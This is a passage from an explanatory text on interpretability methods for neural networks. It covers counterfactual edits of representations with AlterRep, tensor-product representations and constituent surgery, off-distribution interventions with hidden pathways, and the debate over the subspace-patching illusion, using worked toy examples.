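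Rozanova and colleagues added the directions back in the order INLP had found them. Accuracy rose steeply with the directions for the correct answer, for the two features combined and for the relation between the phrases. It rose hardly faster with the directions for monotonicity than with random ones, so the researchers don't claim that the model depends on that feature. These results match what the task requires much better than the amnesic results do. But accuracy always recovers eventually as directions are added, so only the speed of the recovery is informative. The random controls also varied a great deal. Three random directions sometimes restored the model's full accuracy and sometimes barely raised it, so a comparison with a single random draw could suggest either that the model depends on a feature or that it doesn't.

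### Pushing a representation across the boundary

Erasing a property can at best show that a network uses it. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced a method called AlterRep, which changes the property to a chosen value instead. It starts with the same projection, and then moves the representation to the side of the probe's boundary that the researcher wants. For a single probe with the score s(h) = u·h + b, moving to the positive side amounts to

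h′ = h − s(h)u + α|s(h)|u

The first two terms put the representation on the boundary, and the last term moves it off by α times its original distance. A minus sign before α moves it to the negative side. With α = 1, a representation on the wrong side moves to its mirror image across the boundary.

In the AND network, the probe for p has its boundary at 0.5, so the input [0,1] has a score of −0.5. Moving it to the positive side with α = 1 gives exactly the representation of [1,1], and the answer changes to "true", as it should if the network uses p as AND requires. Projection could not have shown this, because it never turns p on. With α = 2, however, even [0,0] gives O = 0.12 and "true", although turning on p should not be enough when q is 0. The edit has moved p to 1.5, a value that no real input produces. A researcher should therefore check that the result doesn't depend on a large α.

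Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to study how BERT models of different sizes process relative clauses. In "The teacher that the students admire is here", the verb "is" lies outside the relative clause and agrees with "teacher". A verb inside the clause would have to agree with "students". If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar does, changing the representation from "outside" to "inside" should shift its predictions towards "are". The researchers found that the models did use clause boundaries this way. The boundary information also carried over to a considerable extent from one type of relative clause to another, which suggests that BERT represents relative clauses as a general category. Because the predicted change has a specific direction, general damage to the representation is a less likely explanation than it is for a drop in accuracy. The shift could still come from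 a correlated property, since AlterRep moves the representation along whatever directions the probes have learned.

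## Can a representation be edited part by part with tensor products?

Projection and AlterRep treat a property as a direction, which works for properties such as grammatical number. But many tasks also depend on how things are arranged. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a network that simply added up one vector per word would represent both identically. A network has to keep track of which word is the subject as well as which words are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Paul Smolensky introduced a prominent solution, the tensor-product representation, in 1987 and described it more fully in a 1990 journal paper. A tensor-product representation can also be edited by subtracting one part of the structure and adding another in its place.

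### Binding and unbinding

Smolensky describes a structure as a set of fillers, each of which occupies a role. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" fills the role of object. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. Binding them means multiplying each number in f by each number in r. The result is a grid of numbers, the outer product f ⊗ r. The whole structure is the sum of these grids:

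T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Take strings of two letters, with fillers A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). Let the first position have the role vector r1 = (0.940, 0.342) and the second r2 = (−0.342, 0.940). Each grid has two rows. To turn AB into BB, we subtract A bound to r1 and add B bound to r1:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊗ r1 | (0.940, 0.342) | (0, 0) |
| B ⊗ r2 | (0, 0) | (−0.342, 0.940) |
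| AB, their sum | (0.940, 0.342) | (−0.342, 0.940) |
| AB − A ⊗ r1 | (0, 0) | (−0.342, 0.940) |
| AB − A ⊗ r1 + B ⊗ r1 | (0, 0) | (0.598, 1.282) |

The last line equals the grid for BB built from scratch, since B ⊗ r1 + B ⊗ r2 puts r1 + r2 in the bottom row. The grid for BA has (−0.342, 0.940) on top and (0.940, 0.342) below, which differs from the grid for AB, so the representation preserves order.

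Unbinding recovers the filler of a given role. If we multiply the grid for AB by r1, each filler comes back scaled by the dot product of its own role with r1:

T r1 = (r1·r1) A + (r2·r1) B = 1 × A + 0 × B = A

This works because the two roles are orthogonal and have length 1. If the roles were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) instead, multiplying by the first would return A + 0.6B rather than A. But multiplying by (1, −0.75) would return A alone, because that vector has a dot product of 1 with the first role and 0 with the second. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that such unbinding vectors always exist when the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. If we added a third role equal to r1 + r2, the string with A in the first two positions would have the same grid as the string with A only in the third, and no method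 could tell them apart.

The edit doesn't require unbinding, but the experimenter has to know which filler she is replacing. If she applied the same edit to BB, the first position would hold 2B − A, which isn't a letter. Null-space projection doesn't require this knowledge, since it removes whatever lies along the chosen direction.

### The AND network as a sum of parts

The AND network is the simplest case of a tensor-product representation. Its hidden layer is

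h = p r1 + q r2

with the same r1 and r2 as above, and its fillers are the single numbers p and q. On [1,1], changing p's filler from 1 to 0 subtracts r1 and gives (−0.342, 0.940). Null-space projection produced the same vector, with O = −1.20 and the answer "false".

Like AlterRep and unlike projection, the tensor-product edit can also turn p on, which it does by adding r1. In the shifted network, projecting to zero lowered O to −6.13, whereas the tensor-product edit gives the correct value of −1.20 because it subtracts only the difference between the two fillers and leaves the offset in place.

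### Fitting the sum to trained networks

We know the roles in the AND network because we know its weights. In a trained network, researchers have to test whether the representations have a tensor-product form. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested this in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. Each network had an encoder that compressed a sequence of up to six digits into one vector, and a decoder that produced the output from that vector.

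The researchers fitted a second model to the encoder's vectors, which they call a tensor product decomposition network. It has one learned vector for each digit and one for each role, and it computes

ê = M(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ)

where M is a learned linear map. The map is needed because a trained network has no reason to store the grid in its original layout. Training brings ê as close as possible to the encoder's vector. The researchers then give ê to the original decoder, without any further training, and count how often the whole output is right. This is the substitution accuracy.

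The researcher has to choose the roles in advance. McCoy and colleagues compared six schemes, in which a digit's role was:

- its position from the left;
- its position from the right;
- both positions together;
- the digits on either side of it;
- its position in a tree built over the sequence;
- the same for every digit, which discards order.

They trained networks that read in one direction on four tasks. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends. The table gives substitution accuracy in percent, averaged over five networks:

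| Task | Left | Right | Both | Neighbours | Tree | Same role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87 | 11 | 99 | 28 | 25 | 0 |
| Reverse | 6 | 99 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| Interleave | 27 | 18 | 99 | 63 | 36 | 0 |
| Sort | 90 | 90 | 92 | 88 | 89 | 89 |

The best scheme depends on the task. Reversing a sequence starts from its right end, and roles based on position from the right fit almost perfectly. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and discarding that order barely worsens the fit. The schemes that fail show that the fitted model isn't flexible enough to reproduce arbitrary sets of vectors. Roles based on neighbours usually fit worse than roles based on position, even though there are many more of them.

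The scheme that uses both positions can always fit at least as well as one that uses a single position, though, because it contains all the same information. Its 99% on copying therefore doesn't show that the network counts from both ends.

No scheme fitted the networks that read and wrote in both directions at once. These networks copied only 83% of sequences correctly, so they may not have learned a reliable code for order. They may also have used untested roles, or a code that isn't a tensor-product representation. When McCoy and colleagues combined different encoders and decoders, the decoder had more influence than the encoder on which roles fitted.

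#### Sentence encoders

The fit was much weaker for four models that encode English sentences. McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on each model's own vectors and counted how often the classifiers gave the same answer for the fitted vectors as for the originals. On three of four tasks, such as rating the sentiment of film reviews, giving every word the same role worked about as well as any other scheme.

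Order mattered more when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, a model that processes sentences as trees, the answers agreed in 76% of cases with tree roles and in 58% with a single role. For the Skip-thought model, agreement did not exceed 37% under any scheme, barely above chance for three possible answers.

A test with sentence analogies found more structure. If roles are positions from the left, for example, the vectors should satisfy

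"I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know"

because both sides reduce to "now" in the third position. Other equations hold only under other role schemes. In all four models, the equations for representations without order fitted worst. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models probably encode some structure, but that information about which words are present mostly drowns it out.

### Learning the roles and editing one constituent

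A high substitution accuracy shows that the fitted vector can replace the original as a whole, but not that the decoder treats the vector as a set of parts. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* by editing one part at a time. They also removed the need to guess the roles.

The ROLE model has 50 role vectors available. A small recurrent network reads the input and gives each word a weighted mixture of them. During training, a penalty pushes each mixture towards a single role. The penalty applies only to ROLE, so it doesn't make the network under study more structured.

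The network had learned SCAN, a task that involves translating commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left" becomes two left turns and a jump, and "X after Y" means that the actions for Y come first. The network got 98.47% of test commands entirely right. Its decoder got 94.83% right when it received ROLE's approximation instead of the encoder's output, compared with 44% for the best of six hand-made role schemes. ROLE's approximation allowed a word to have a mixture of roles. When the researchers assigned each word only its strongest role, accuracy fell to 81.71%, but it rose to 92.44% after they refitted the other vectors to these discrete roles.

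ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles. Soulos and colleagues wrote 47 rules that predict which role each word receives, and the rules were right for every word in 98.7% of the commands. Some roles have a clear function. For example, role 30 occurs only with the word "and", so it indicates to the decoder that there are two commands to carry out in the order given.

To edit a command, the researchers take the network's own encoding, subtract ROLE's vector for a word in its role, and add the vector for another word in the same role. They call this constituent surgery. One series starts from the encoding of "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" and makes five edits:

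1. "run" becomes "look";
2. "jump" becomes "walk";
3. "left" becomes "right";
4. "twice" becomes "thrice";
5. "opposite" becomes "around".

After each edit, the decoder produced the right actions for the new command. Accuracy stayed high across many such series, even long ones, with a standard deviation below 1% over three runs. Success over a long series is stronger evidence than one successful edit, because small errors in the subtracted and added vectors would build up.

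Soulos and colleagues replaced words only with others of the same grammatical category, and they never replaced "and" or "after", which change the roles of many other words. Even the replacements they did make can affect other words' roles. Under the 47 rules, changing "thrice" to "twice" in the second half of the starting command swaps the roles of "jump" and "opposite", so the edit has to replace three constituents instead of one. They updated these roles too, so an edit that changes one word can change several terms in the sum.

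### What the edit assumes

Constituent surgery depends on two assumptions. One is that the parts add up, so that putting B in place of A in the first position changes the representation by the same vector whatever the other positions contain. The encodings of four strings should then satisfy an equation such as

ABC − AD + BD = BBC

where each string stands for its vector. The AND network passes this kind of test, because turning p on adds r1 whether q is 0 or 1. A network with a hidden unit that is 1 only when p and q are both 1 would fail it. Turning p on changes that unit if q is 1 and leaves it alone if q is 0, so no single vector represents the change in p.

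The other assumption is that the network binds every word to its role by the same rule, so the vectors for "cats" and "subject" should be enough to determine the vector for "cats" as subject. A network could instead have an unrelated vector for each combination. We could still edit such a network by subtraction and addition, but only with combinations whose vectors we had already measured.

Researchers can keep the first assumption by making roles depend on context, as ROLE does. In the unit that needs both inputs, for example, "p when q is 1" and "p when q is 0" could be separate roles. But this weakens the hypothesis. If every word had its own role in every sentence, any set of vectors would fit, so a good fit would not be evidence for the hypothesis. ROLE is far from that extreme, with 16 roles for 20,910 different commands, but its roles are much less tidy than "subject" or "third from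 the left".

### Positions stored as magnitudes

Unbinding also requires each role to have its own direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found recurrent networks in which this isn't true. The networks read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeated them. The smaller networks seem to store each token along the same direction at every position, and to mark the token's position by the size of the vector.

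A toy version uses the fillers A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), with a scale of 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second:

| String | Representation |
|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.1) |
| BA | (0.1, 1) |
| BB | (0, 1.1) |

The larger number identifies the first letter. After subtracting that letter at full size, we can read the second from what is left. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. Their decoder can do this because each token it produces becomes its next input, so it can remove that token from its state before producing another.

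A linear probe can't do the same. All four vectors lie on one line, and the second letter alternates A, B, A, B along it, so no single threshold separates A from B. No direction encodes the second position alone. Projecting out the direction in which the strings differ would remove the information about both positions.

Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about where a token is stored. They used a version of distributed alignment search to look for a separate subspace for each position, and then for each pair of neighbouring tokens. For the onion hypothesis, they learned a vector e for each token and a scale s for each position j, and made the edit

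h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

where s_j can differ between units and consists mainly of a term that grows or shrinks exponentially with j. The table gives the percentage of edits after which the network produced the whole intended sequence:

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
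| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The tests aren't equally hard. The edits to single positions changed about half the sequence at once, while the pair and onion edits each changed one token. But this doesn't explain the difference between 1% and 87% for the pair and onion edits in the network with 64 units. In that network, linear probes and small neural-network probes also failed to read the sequence all at once, but a probe that removed one token at a time read it almost perfectly.

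The onion edit's success alone doesn't show that a network uses magnitudes, because the edit also worked in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. The evidence that the small networks use the onion code is that the onion edit succeeded there while the linear alternatives failed. Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use this code because they lack space. Giving every token in every position its own direction would require about 300 directions in a 64-dimensional state, while the onion code needs 30.

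This is a counterexample to the idea that each part of a representation has its own subspace, which is a problem for methods that rely on that idea, such as projection and distributed alignment search. It is less of a problem for constituent surgery, because the onion edit itself subtracts one scaled token vector and adds another. In the toy version, AB − 1 × A + 1 × B gives (0, 1.1), which is BB. We can write this code as a tensor-product representation in which the role vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0.1. These roles aren't linearly independent, so linear unbinding fails, but the representation is still a sum of its parts. A successful fit or edit therefore doesn't show that a linear probe could read each role separately.

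The experiments covered only recurrent networks with gates that control how much of each input enters the state. Csordás and colleagues think similar codes could arise in transformers, but they did not test this.

### Squares and colours in a transformer

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looked for tensor products in OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes can read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a piece belonging to the player to move, or holds an opponent's piece.

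Those probes use 64 × 3 = 192 unrelated directions. Lee and colleagues treated the squares as roles and their three possible states as fillers. Their probe maps the 512-dimensional activation vector to a grid B and scores each combination by

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

where r_s is the vector for square s and f_c the vector for state c. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for states, it matched the linear probes' accuracy of 99% with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304.

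The saving in parameters is less impressive than it looks. A three-class classifier depends only on the differences between its scores, so linear probes could use just two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters in total. With 64 dimensions for squares, the tensor-product probe could also give each square independent directions, and these matched the linear probes' directions almost perfectly. The evidence for shared structure comes mainly from the smaller versions of the probe and from the learned square vectors, whose arrangement reflects the board's rows and columns.

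To change the state of a square, Lee and colleagues computed

ΔB = r_s (f_new − f_old)ᵀ

and mapped this change back into the activations at every layer. They then compared the moves that the model considered legal with the moves that were legal on the altered board. In 1,000 test positions, the edits left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares together. But adding ordinary linear probe directions worked about as well. The edits show that the model uses its representation of the board, but they don't favour tensor products over separate directions. The researchers also searched over edit strengths for each test position, which makes a low error easier to reach.

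### Moving a word in a language model

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, extended the 2018 method to large language models. They first studied the vectors of full stops in seven models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a list or sentence from the vector of the full stop after it, and fitted tensor products to the same vectors. Replacing one word by subtraction and addition changed the reconstruction as intended, with an accuracy close to the decoder's on unedited vectors. This shows how the information is arranged, but not that the language models use it, because the output came from the decoder.

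For complex sentences, the decoder did better with the fitted vectors than with the original ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 96% of sentences from the fitted vectors and 71% from the original ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a tensor-product structure with some noise, which the fit removes. But the fitted model computes its vectors from the words of the sentence, so it can also restore information that the original vector had lost. High substitution accuracy therefore shows that the decoder can use the fitted structure, but it is weaker evidence that the original vector contained all of that structure.

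The researchers therefore also tested GPT-OSS's answers after replacing the vectors of the input tokens at every layer with fitted ones. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, running short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. In the best role scheme, each token's vector contains that token and all earlier ones, and each role combines two positions, such as "the subject noun, as represented at the object's adjective". With this scheme, accuracy on each task was within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

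Changing a word then means editing its own vector and the vectors of later tokens at every layer. Across 31 kinds of edit, GPT-OSS gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Edits that changed a number in an arithmetic expression were 97.8% accurate. For instance, turning the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 into an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34.

They also kept the filler and changed its role. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as the object's adjective and added it as the subject's. GPT-OSS then continued as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives worked in 98.0% of cases, relative clauses in 95.8% and prepositional phrases in 89.2%. GPT-OSS doesn't add position vectors to its residual stream, so the edits can't have worked simply by replacing such vectors.

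Role edits provide better evidence than filler edits, because changing a filler at every layer is close to changing the word in the prompt. For filler edits, changing only the word's own vectors worked almost as well as changing the later tokens too. Role edits became substantially less accurate when they left the other tokens unchanged, so information about structure seems to be spread over more tokens than information about which word is present. In two of the rewriting tasks, edits that followed sentence structure worked well, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed.

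Unlike activation patching, these edits don't copy a value from another run. Distributed alignment search trains on the outputs of its own interventions, whereas McCoy and colleagues trained only on the vectors and then tested whether the edits changed the output. However, they had to specify the roles by hand for each task, and the experiments on GPT-OSS took more than 3,000 hours of GPU time. Short symbolic programs could also solve all six tasks, so the results may not carry over to ordinary text.

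To test whether binding works the same way for every combination, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when fitting the tensor products. For example, they fitted letter sequences that never had C in third position, then tested sequences that did. If the network stored each combination as an unrelated vector, the fit could at best assign the letters from unseen combinations to the remaining positions at random. With n unseen combinations, the chance of getting them all right would be 1/n!, or one in six for three combinations.

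The fits did far better than this for the full stops in all seven language models, for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic, and for almost all the small networks. The arithmetic edits may therefore work without a shared binding rule, since every combination they used could have its own vector.

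## What if the altered representation is one the network never produces?

Every intervention passes a new vector to the later layers, usually with no guarantee that a real input could have produced it. A vector unlike any that real inputs produce is called off-distribution. The later layers still compute an output from it, but training shaped only their response to vectors that real inputs produce, so the output may reveal little about how the network normally works.

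Even in the AND network, an intervention can create a representation that the network never produces. Each of the four inputs gives a different h1 and a different h2, so swapping h1 between two different inputs always creates an off-distribution combination. This happens in 12 of the 16 pairs of base and source, and in 11 of those 12 the network still gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. A right answer therefore doesn't show that the vector was one the network normally produces.

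### Why swaps leave the real range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping individual units creates such vectors for almost any arrangement of real activations. In the simplest case, the representations of one class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Let the source be c + (r, 0) and the base c + (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Giving the base the source's first coordinate produces c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

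√(r² + r²) = 1.41r

The new point lies well outside the disc, although both of its coordinates come from real points. But if the points are spread evenly over the disc and we draw base and source at random, only about 9% of swaps land outside it. The proof shows that someone who tries enough swaps will leave the real range, but not that a typical swap will.

The exception is a set in which every combination of coordinate values occurs. If such a set also has no gaps or dents, it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The AND network's hidden vectors include all four combinations of 0 and 1 in the rotated coordinates y1 and y2, so swapping y1 always gives a vector the network produces. They don't include every combination of h1 and h2. Whether a swap is safe in this way also depends on which inputs occur. If [1,1] never occurred, copying p from [1,0] into [0,1] would create a vector the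 network had never produced, even in the rotated coordinates.

Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence caused by three common methods in language models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added the average difference between two conditions to the activations and, in a separate test, replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They also ran boundless DAS on the price-range task for which Wu and colleagues had introduced it. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to move the vectors of one set to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered vectors were farther from real vectors than two sets of real vectors were from each other, even where the interventions had the intended effect on behaviour. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, since some divergence doesn't affect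 the conclusion.

### Divergence that does no harm

A change v to a representation h has no effect on the next layer if the layer's weights W send v to zero, because then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

For the input [1,1], adding (0.5, −0.5) to the AND network's hidden layer gives (1.098, 0.782). No input produces these values, but the output O is still 0.08. Directions like this one, which don't affect the network's output, are not necessarily related to a probe's null space.

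Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything that follows the intervention. If ψ is the rest of the network and X a set of real representations, the harmless changes are those v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested. Adding (0.5, −0.5) doesn't matter to a claim about O, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how much h1 usually contributes. Likewise, a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter a layer in between. An experimenter may make such a change deliberately, to test whether the network ignores a direction.

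Changes can also be harmless because later layers use only part of what a direction contains. Suppose they respond only to whether a quantity b is positive, and b is 1 when another quantity a is low and 3 when a is high. Swapping b between two inputs can combine a high a with b = 1, which never happens naturally, but b is still positive, so the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues count this as harmless to the claim that the researcher has found the right directions. It doesn't quite fit their formula, however, because the change v, which lowers b by 2, is harmless when b starts at 3 but would make b negative, and so could change the output, when b starts at 1.

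### A class change through a silent unit

Off-distribution vectors are more troubling when they produce the expected answer by a route that the network never uses. Grant and colleagues construct an example with a representation of four numbers, (a, b, c, d), which feeds three units:

u1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The score is u1 + u2 + u3, and the network outputs "class A" if the score is above 0 and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two representations that the network actually produces. Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so adding the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B representation should turn it into a class A one.

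| Representation | (a, b, c, d) | u1 | u2 | u3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference changes both answers from B to A. B2's answer changes through u1, which A1 also uses, but B1's changes entirely through u3, which is 0 on every real input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that the network distinguishes the classes along the difference vector, but B1's answer changed because the intervention activated a part of the network that plays no role in the real task.

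Grant and colleagues also project the altered vectors onto the convex hull of class A, which contains every weighted average of A1 and A2. The answer then no longer changes to A, and they conclude that the divergence had caused the effect. But the failure after projection is partly due to the choice of hull, which itself contains vectors that the network never produces. The projection sends both altered vectors to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of A1 and A2, which has a score of 0 and which the network would therefore classify as B.

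### Changes that wait for a context

An edit can also have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. To show this, Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number t that depends on the context:

score for A = u1 + u2 + 0.5u3

score for B = 0.25

score for C = u3 + t − 1

The highest score wins, and A wins ties with B. On real inputs u3 is 0, so C can win only if t is above 1.25. Adding the difference vector to B1 raises u3 to 0.5. A then scores 0.25 and C scores t − 0.5, so C wins if t is above 0.75.

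If the researcher tests the edit only where t is below 0.75, the network answers A every time and the edit seems clean. But if t is 1, the network answers C, which it would not do for any real input in that context. A researcher can't test every context, so good results in the ones she tested don't rule out a change like this in others.

### Training the edit to stay close

One remedy is to make closeness to real vectors part of the training. For each swap, Grant and colleagues find real inputs whose variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and average their representations. They call this average h* the counterfactual latent vector. If ĥ is the representation after the swap, the counterfactual latent loss is

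L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

The added loss is small when ĥ is close to h* and points in the same direction. The total loss is the usual loss of distributed alignment search plus the added loss multiplied by a weight ε.

They first tried this on boundless DAS and the price-range task. With small values of ε, the altered representations moved closer to the real ones and the accuracy of the swaps did not fall. Prices can take so many values that the dataset seldom contained a real input with the right combination of variables, so they had to generate one for each swap.

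They also tested a version that applies the loss only to the directions that carry the variables and can replace the usual loss altogether. The test used artificial representations with two meaningful features, 16 noise dimensions and ten classes. The usual loss gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the two features and a swap accuracy of 99.7%, while the new loss alone gave 0.007 and 99.9%.

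The alignments trained this way also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Over 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the distance, and the distance explained 73% of the variance. However, those runs used three different combinations of losses, and the correlation may partly reflect some other difference between them. It therefore doesn't show that the divergence itself caused the poorer transfer.

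The loss has other limits, most of which Grant and colleagues acknowledge. It reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and a small remaining divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. They have shown better transfer only on simple artificial data. Using an average is also a problem. In the example with u1, u2 and u3, the counterfactual latent vector for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so the loss would pull the edit towards a vector that the network assigns to class B.

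### The subspace-patching illusion

Searches for a direction to swap are especially likely to find hidden pathways, because gradient descent will use any route that produces the intended output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen with a network that only copies its input x. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × a + 2 × b + 1 × c

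where a, b and c are the three hidden units. Unit c carries the input to the output. Unit a also holds the input, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. Unit b could affect the output, but it is always 0, so it is dormant.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Replacing c with its source value gives (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as expected. Suppose we instead swap the direction that combines a and b equally, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two inputs differ along this direction only because a differs, but the swap spreads the difference over both a and b, which gives (3, 2, 1) and the output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect the same output if this direction carried the input, although c has not changed. The swap used the information in a, which is disconnected from the output, to activate b, which is normally dormant but affects the output.

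Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. The model's name-mover heads rely on information about which of the two names comes first. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 supply this information, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the order of the names in that MLP's hidden activations, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They swapped activations along each direction, then repeated each swap with part of the direction removed. For the MLP, they removed the part that its output weights send to zero, which cannot affect later components. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they removed the part that the name-mover heads do not use.

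The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A figure above 100% means the average preference reversed.

| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Stream: all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |
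| Stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream: direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, the learned direction removed almost half of the preference, even though swapping all the activations slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part that can't influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream had neither problem. It also closely matched the direction that the name-mover heads' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

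Makelov and colleagues can't exclude the possibility that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out, and that the swap separates them, but they give good reasons to doubt it. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction isn't evidence of what the MLP has learned. They also argue that such directions should exist in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream, because the MLP's activations will generally reflect the communicated feature and some combination of them will be able to write it back to the stream. It would be surprising if every such MLP were involved in the task.

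The same argument may explain why ROME can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, as Hase and colleagues found. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL by intervening on one direction of an MLP's activations. In layers 20 to 35, the interventions were very similar to the edits, and they had almost no effect without the ignored part of the direction. ROME can therefore succeed by activating a dormant route in a layer that never stored the fact.

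### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real activations usually vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can also have an ignored part. Even unit c in the copying network fails the test. Removing the part of its direction (0, 0, 1) that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this shorter vector in the swap formula raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, and this increase of 0.8 is 20% of the original effect.

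This is a sound objection to the copying network as an illustration. By the same formula, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the real one. If we instead rescale the shortened directions to length 1, both keep their whole effect, because the network has only one output and both directions become the direction of its output weights. Neither version of the test identifies the illusion here. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction play the role of c. They assume the boundary between an MLP and the rest of a transformer is more meaningful than the axes of a toy hidden layer.

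Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, although the model gets over 90% right. They interpret this as distributed alignment search correctly finding nothing. In their own replication, the method reached about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also criticise the measure of removed preference. If the probability of one name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, about half of the preference is gone, but the model still prefers the same name. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which makes overfitting likely.

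Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the point about the low percentage. Several components usually share a task, so one that consistently removes nearly half of a preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. They also tested the IOI directions on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting is a poor explanation in that case.

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, because both groups conclude that the layer 8 MLP hardly carries the order of the names. A researcher who counted changed answers would have reached that conclusion from the swap itself, while one who measured logit differences would have attributed nearly half the effect to the MLP and needed the whole-MLP swap to notice the mistake. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) treats the swap of all activations as a reference rather than an upper limit, because swapping a few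 directions can have a larger effect. In the residual stream, even the faithful direction removed more of the preference than swapping all the activations did. A direction's large effect is much more suspicious when the component containing it has none.

### Alignments that can fit almost any algorithm

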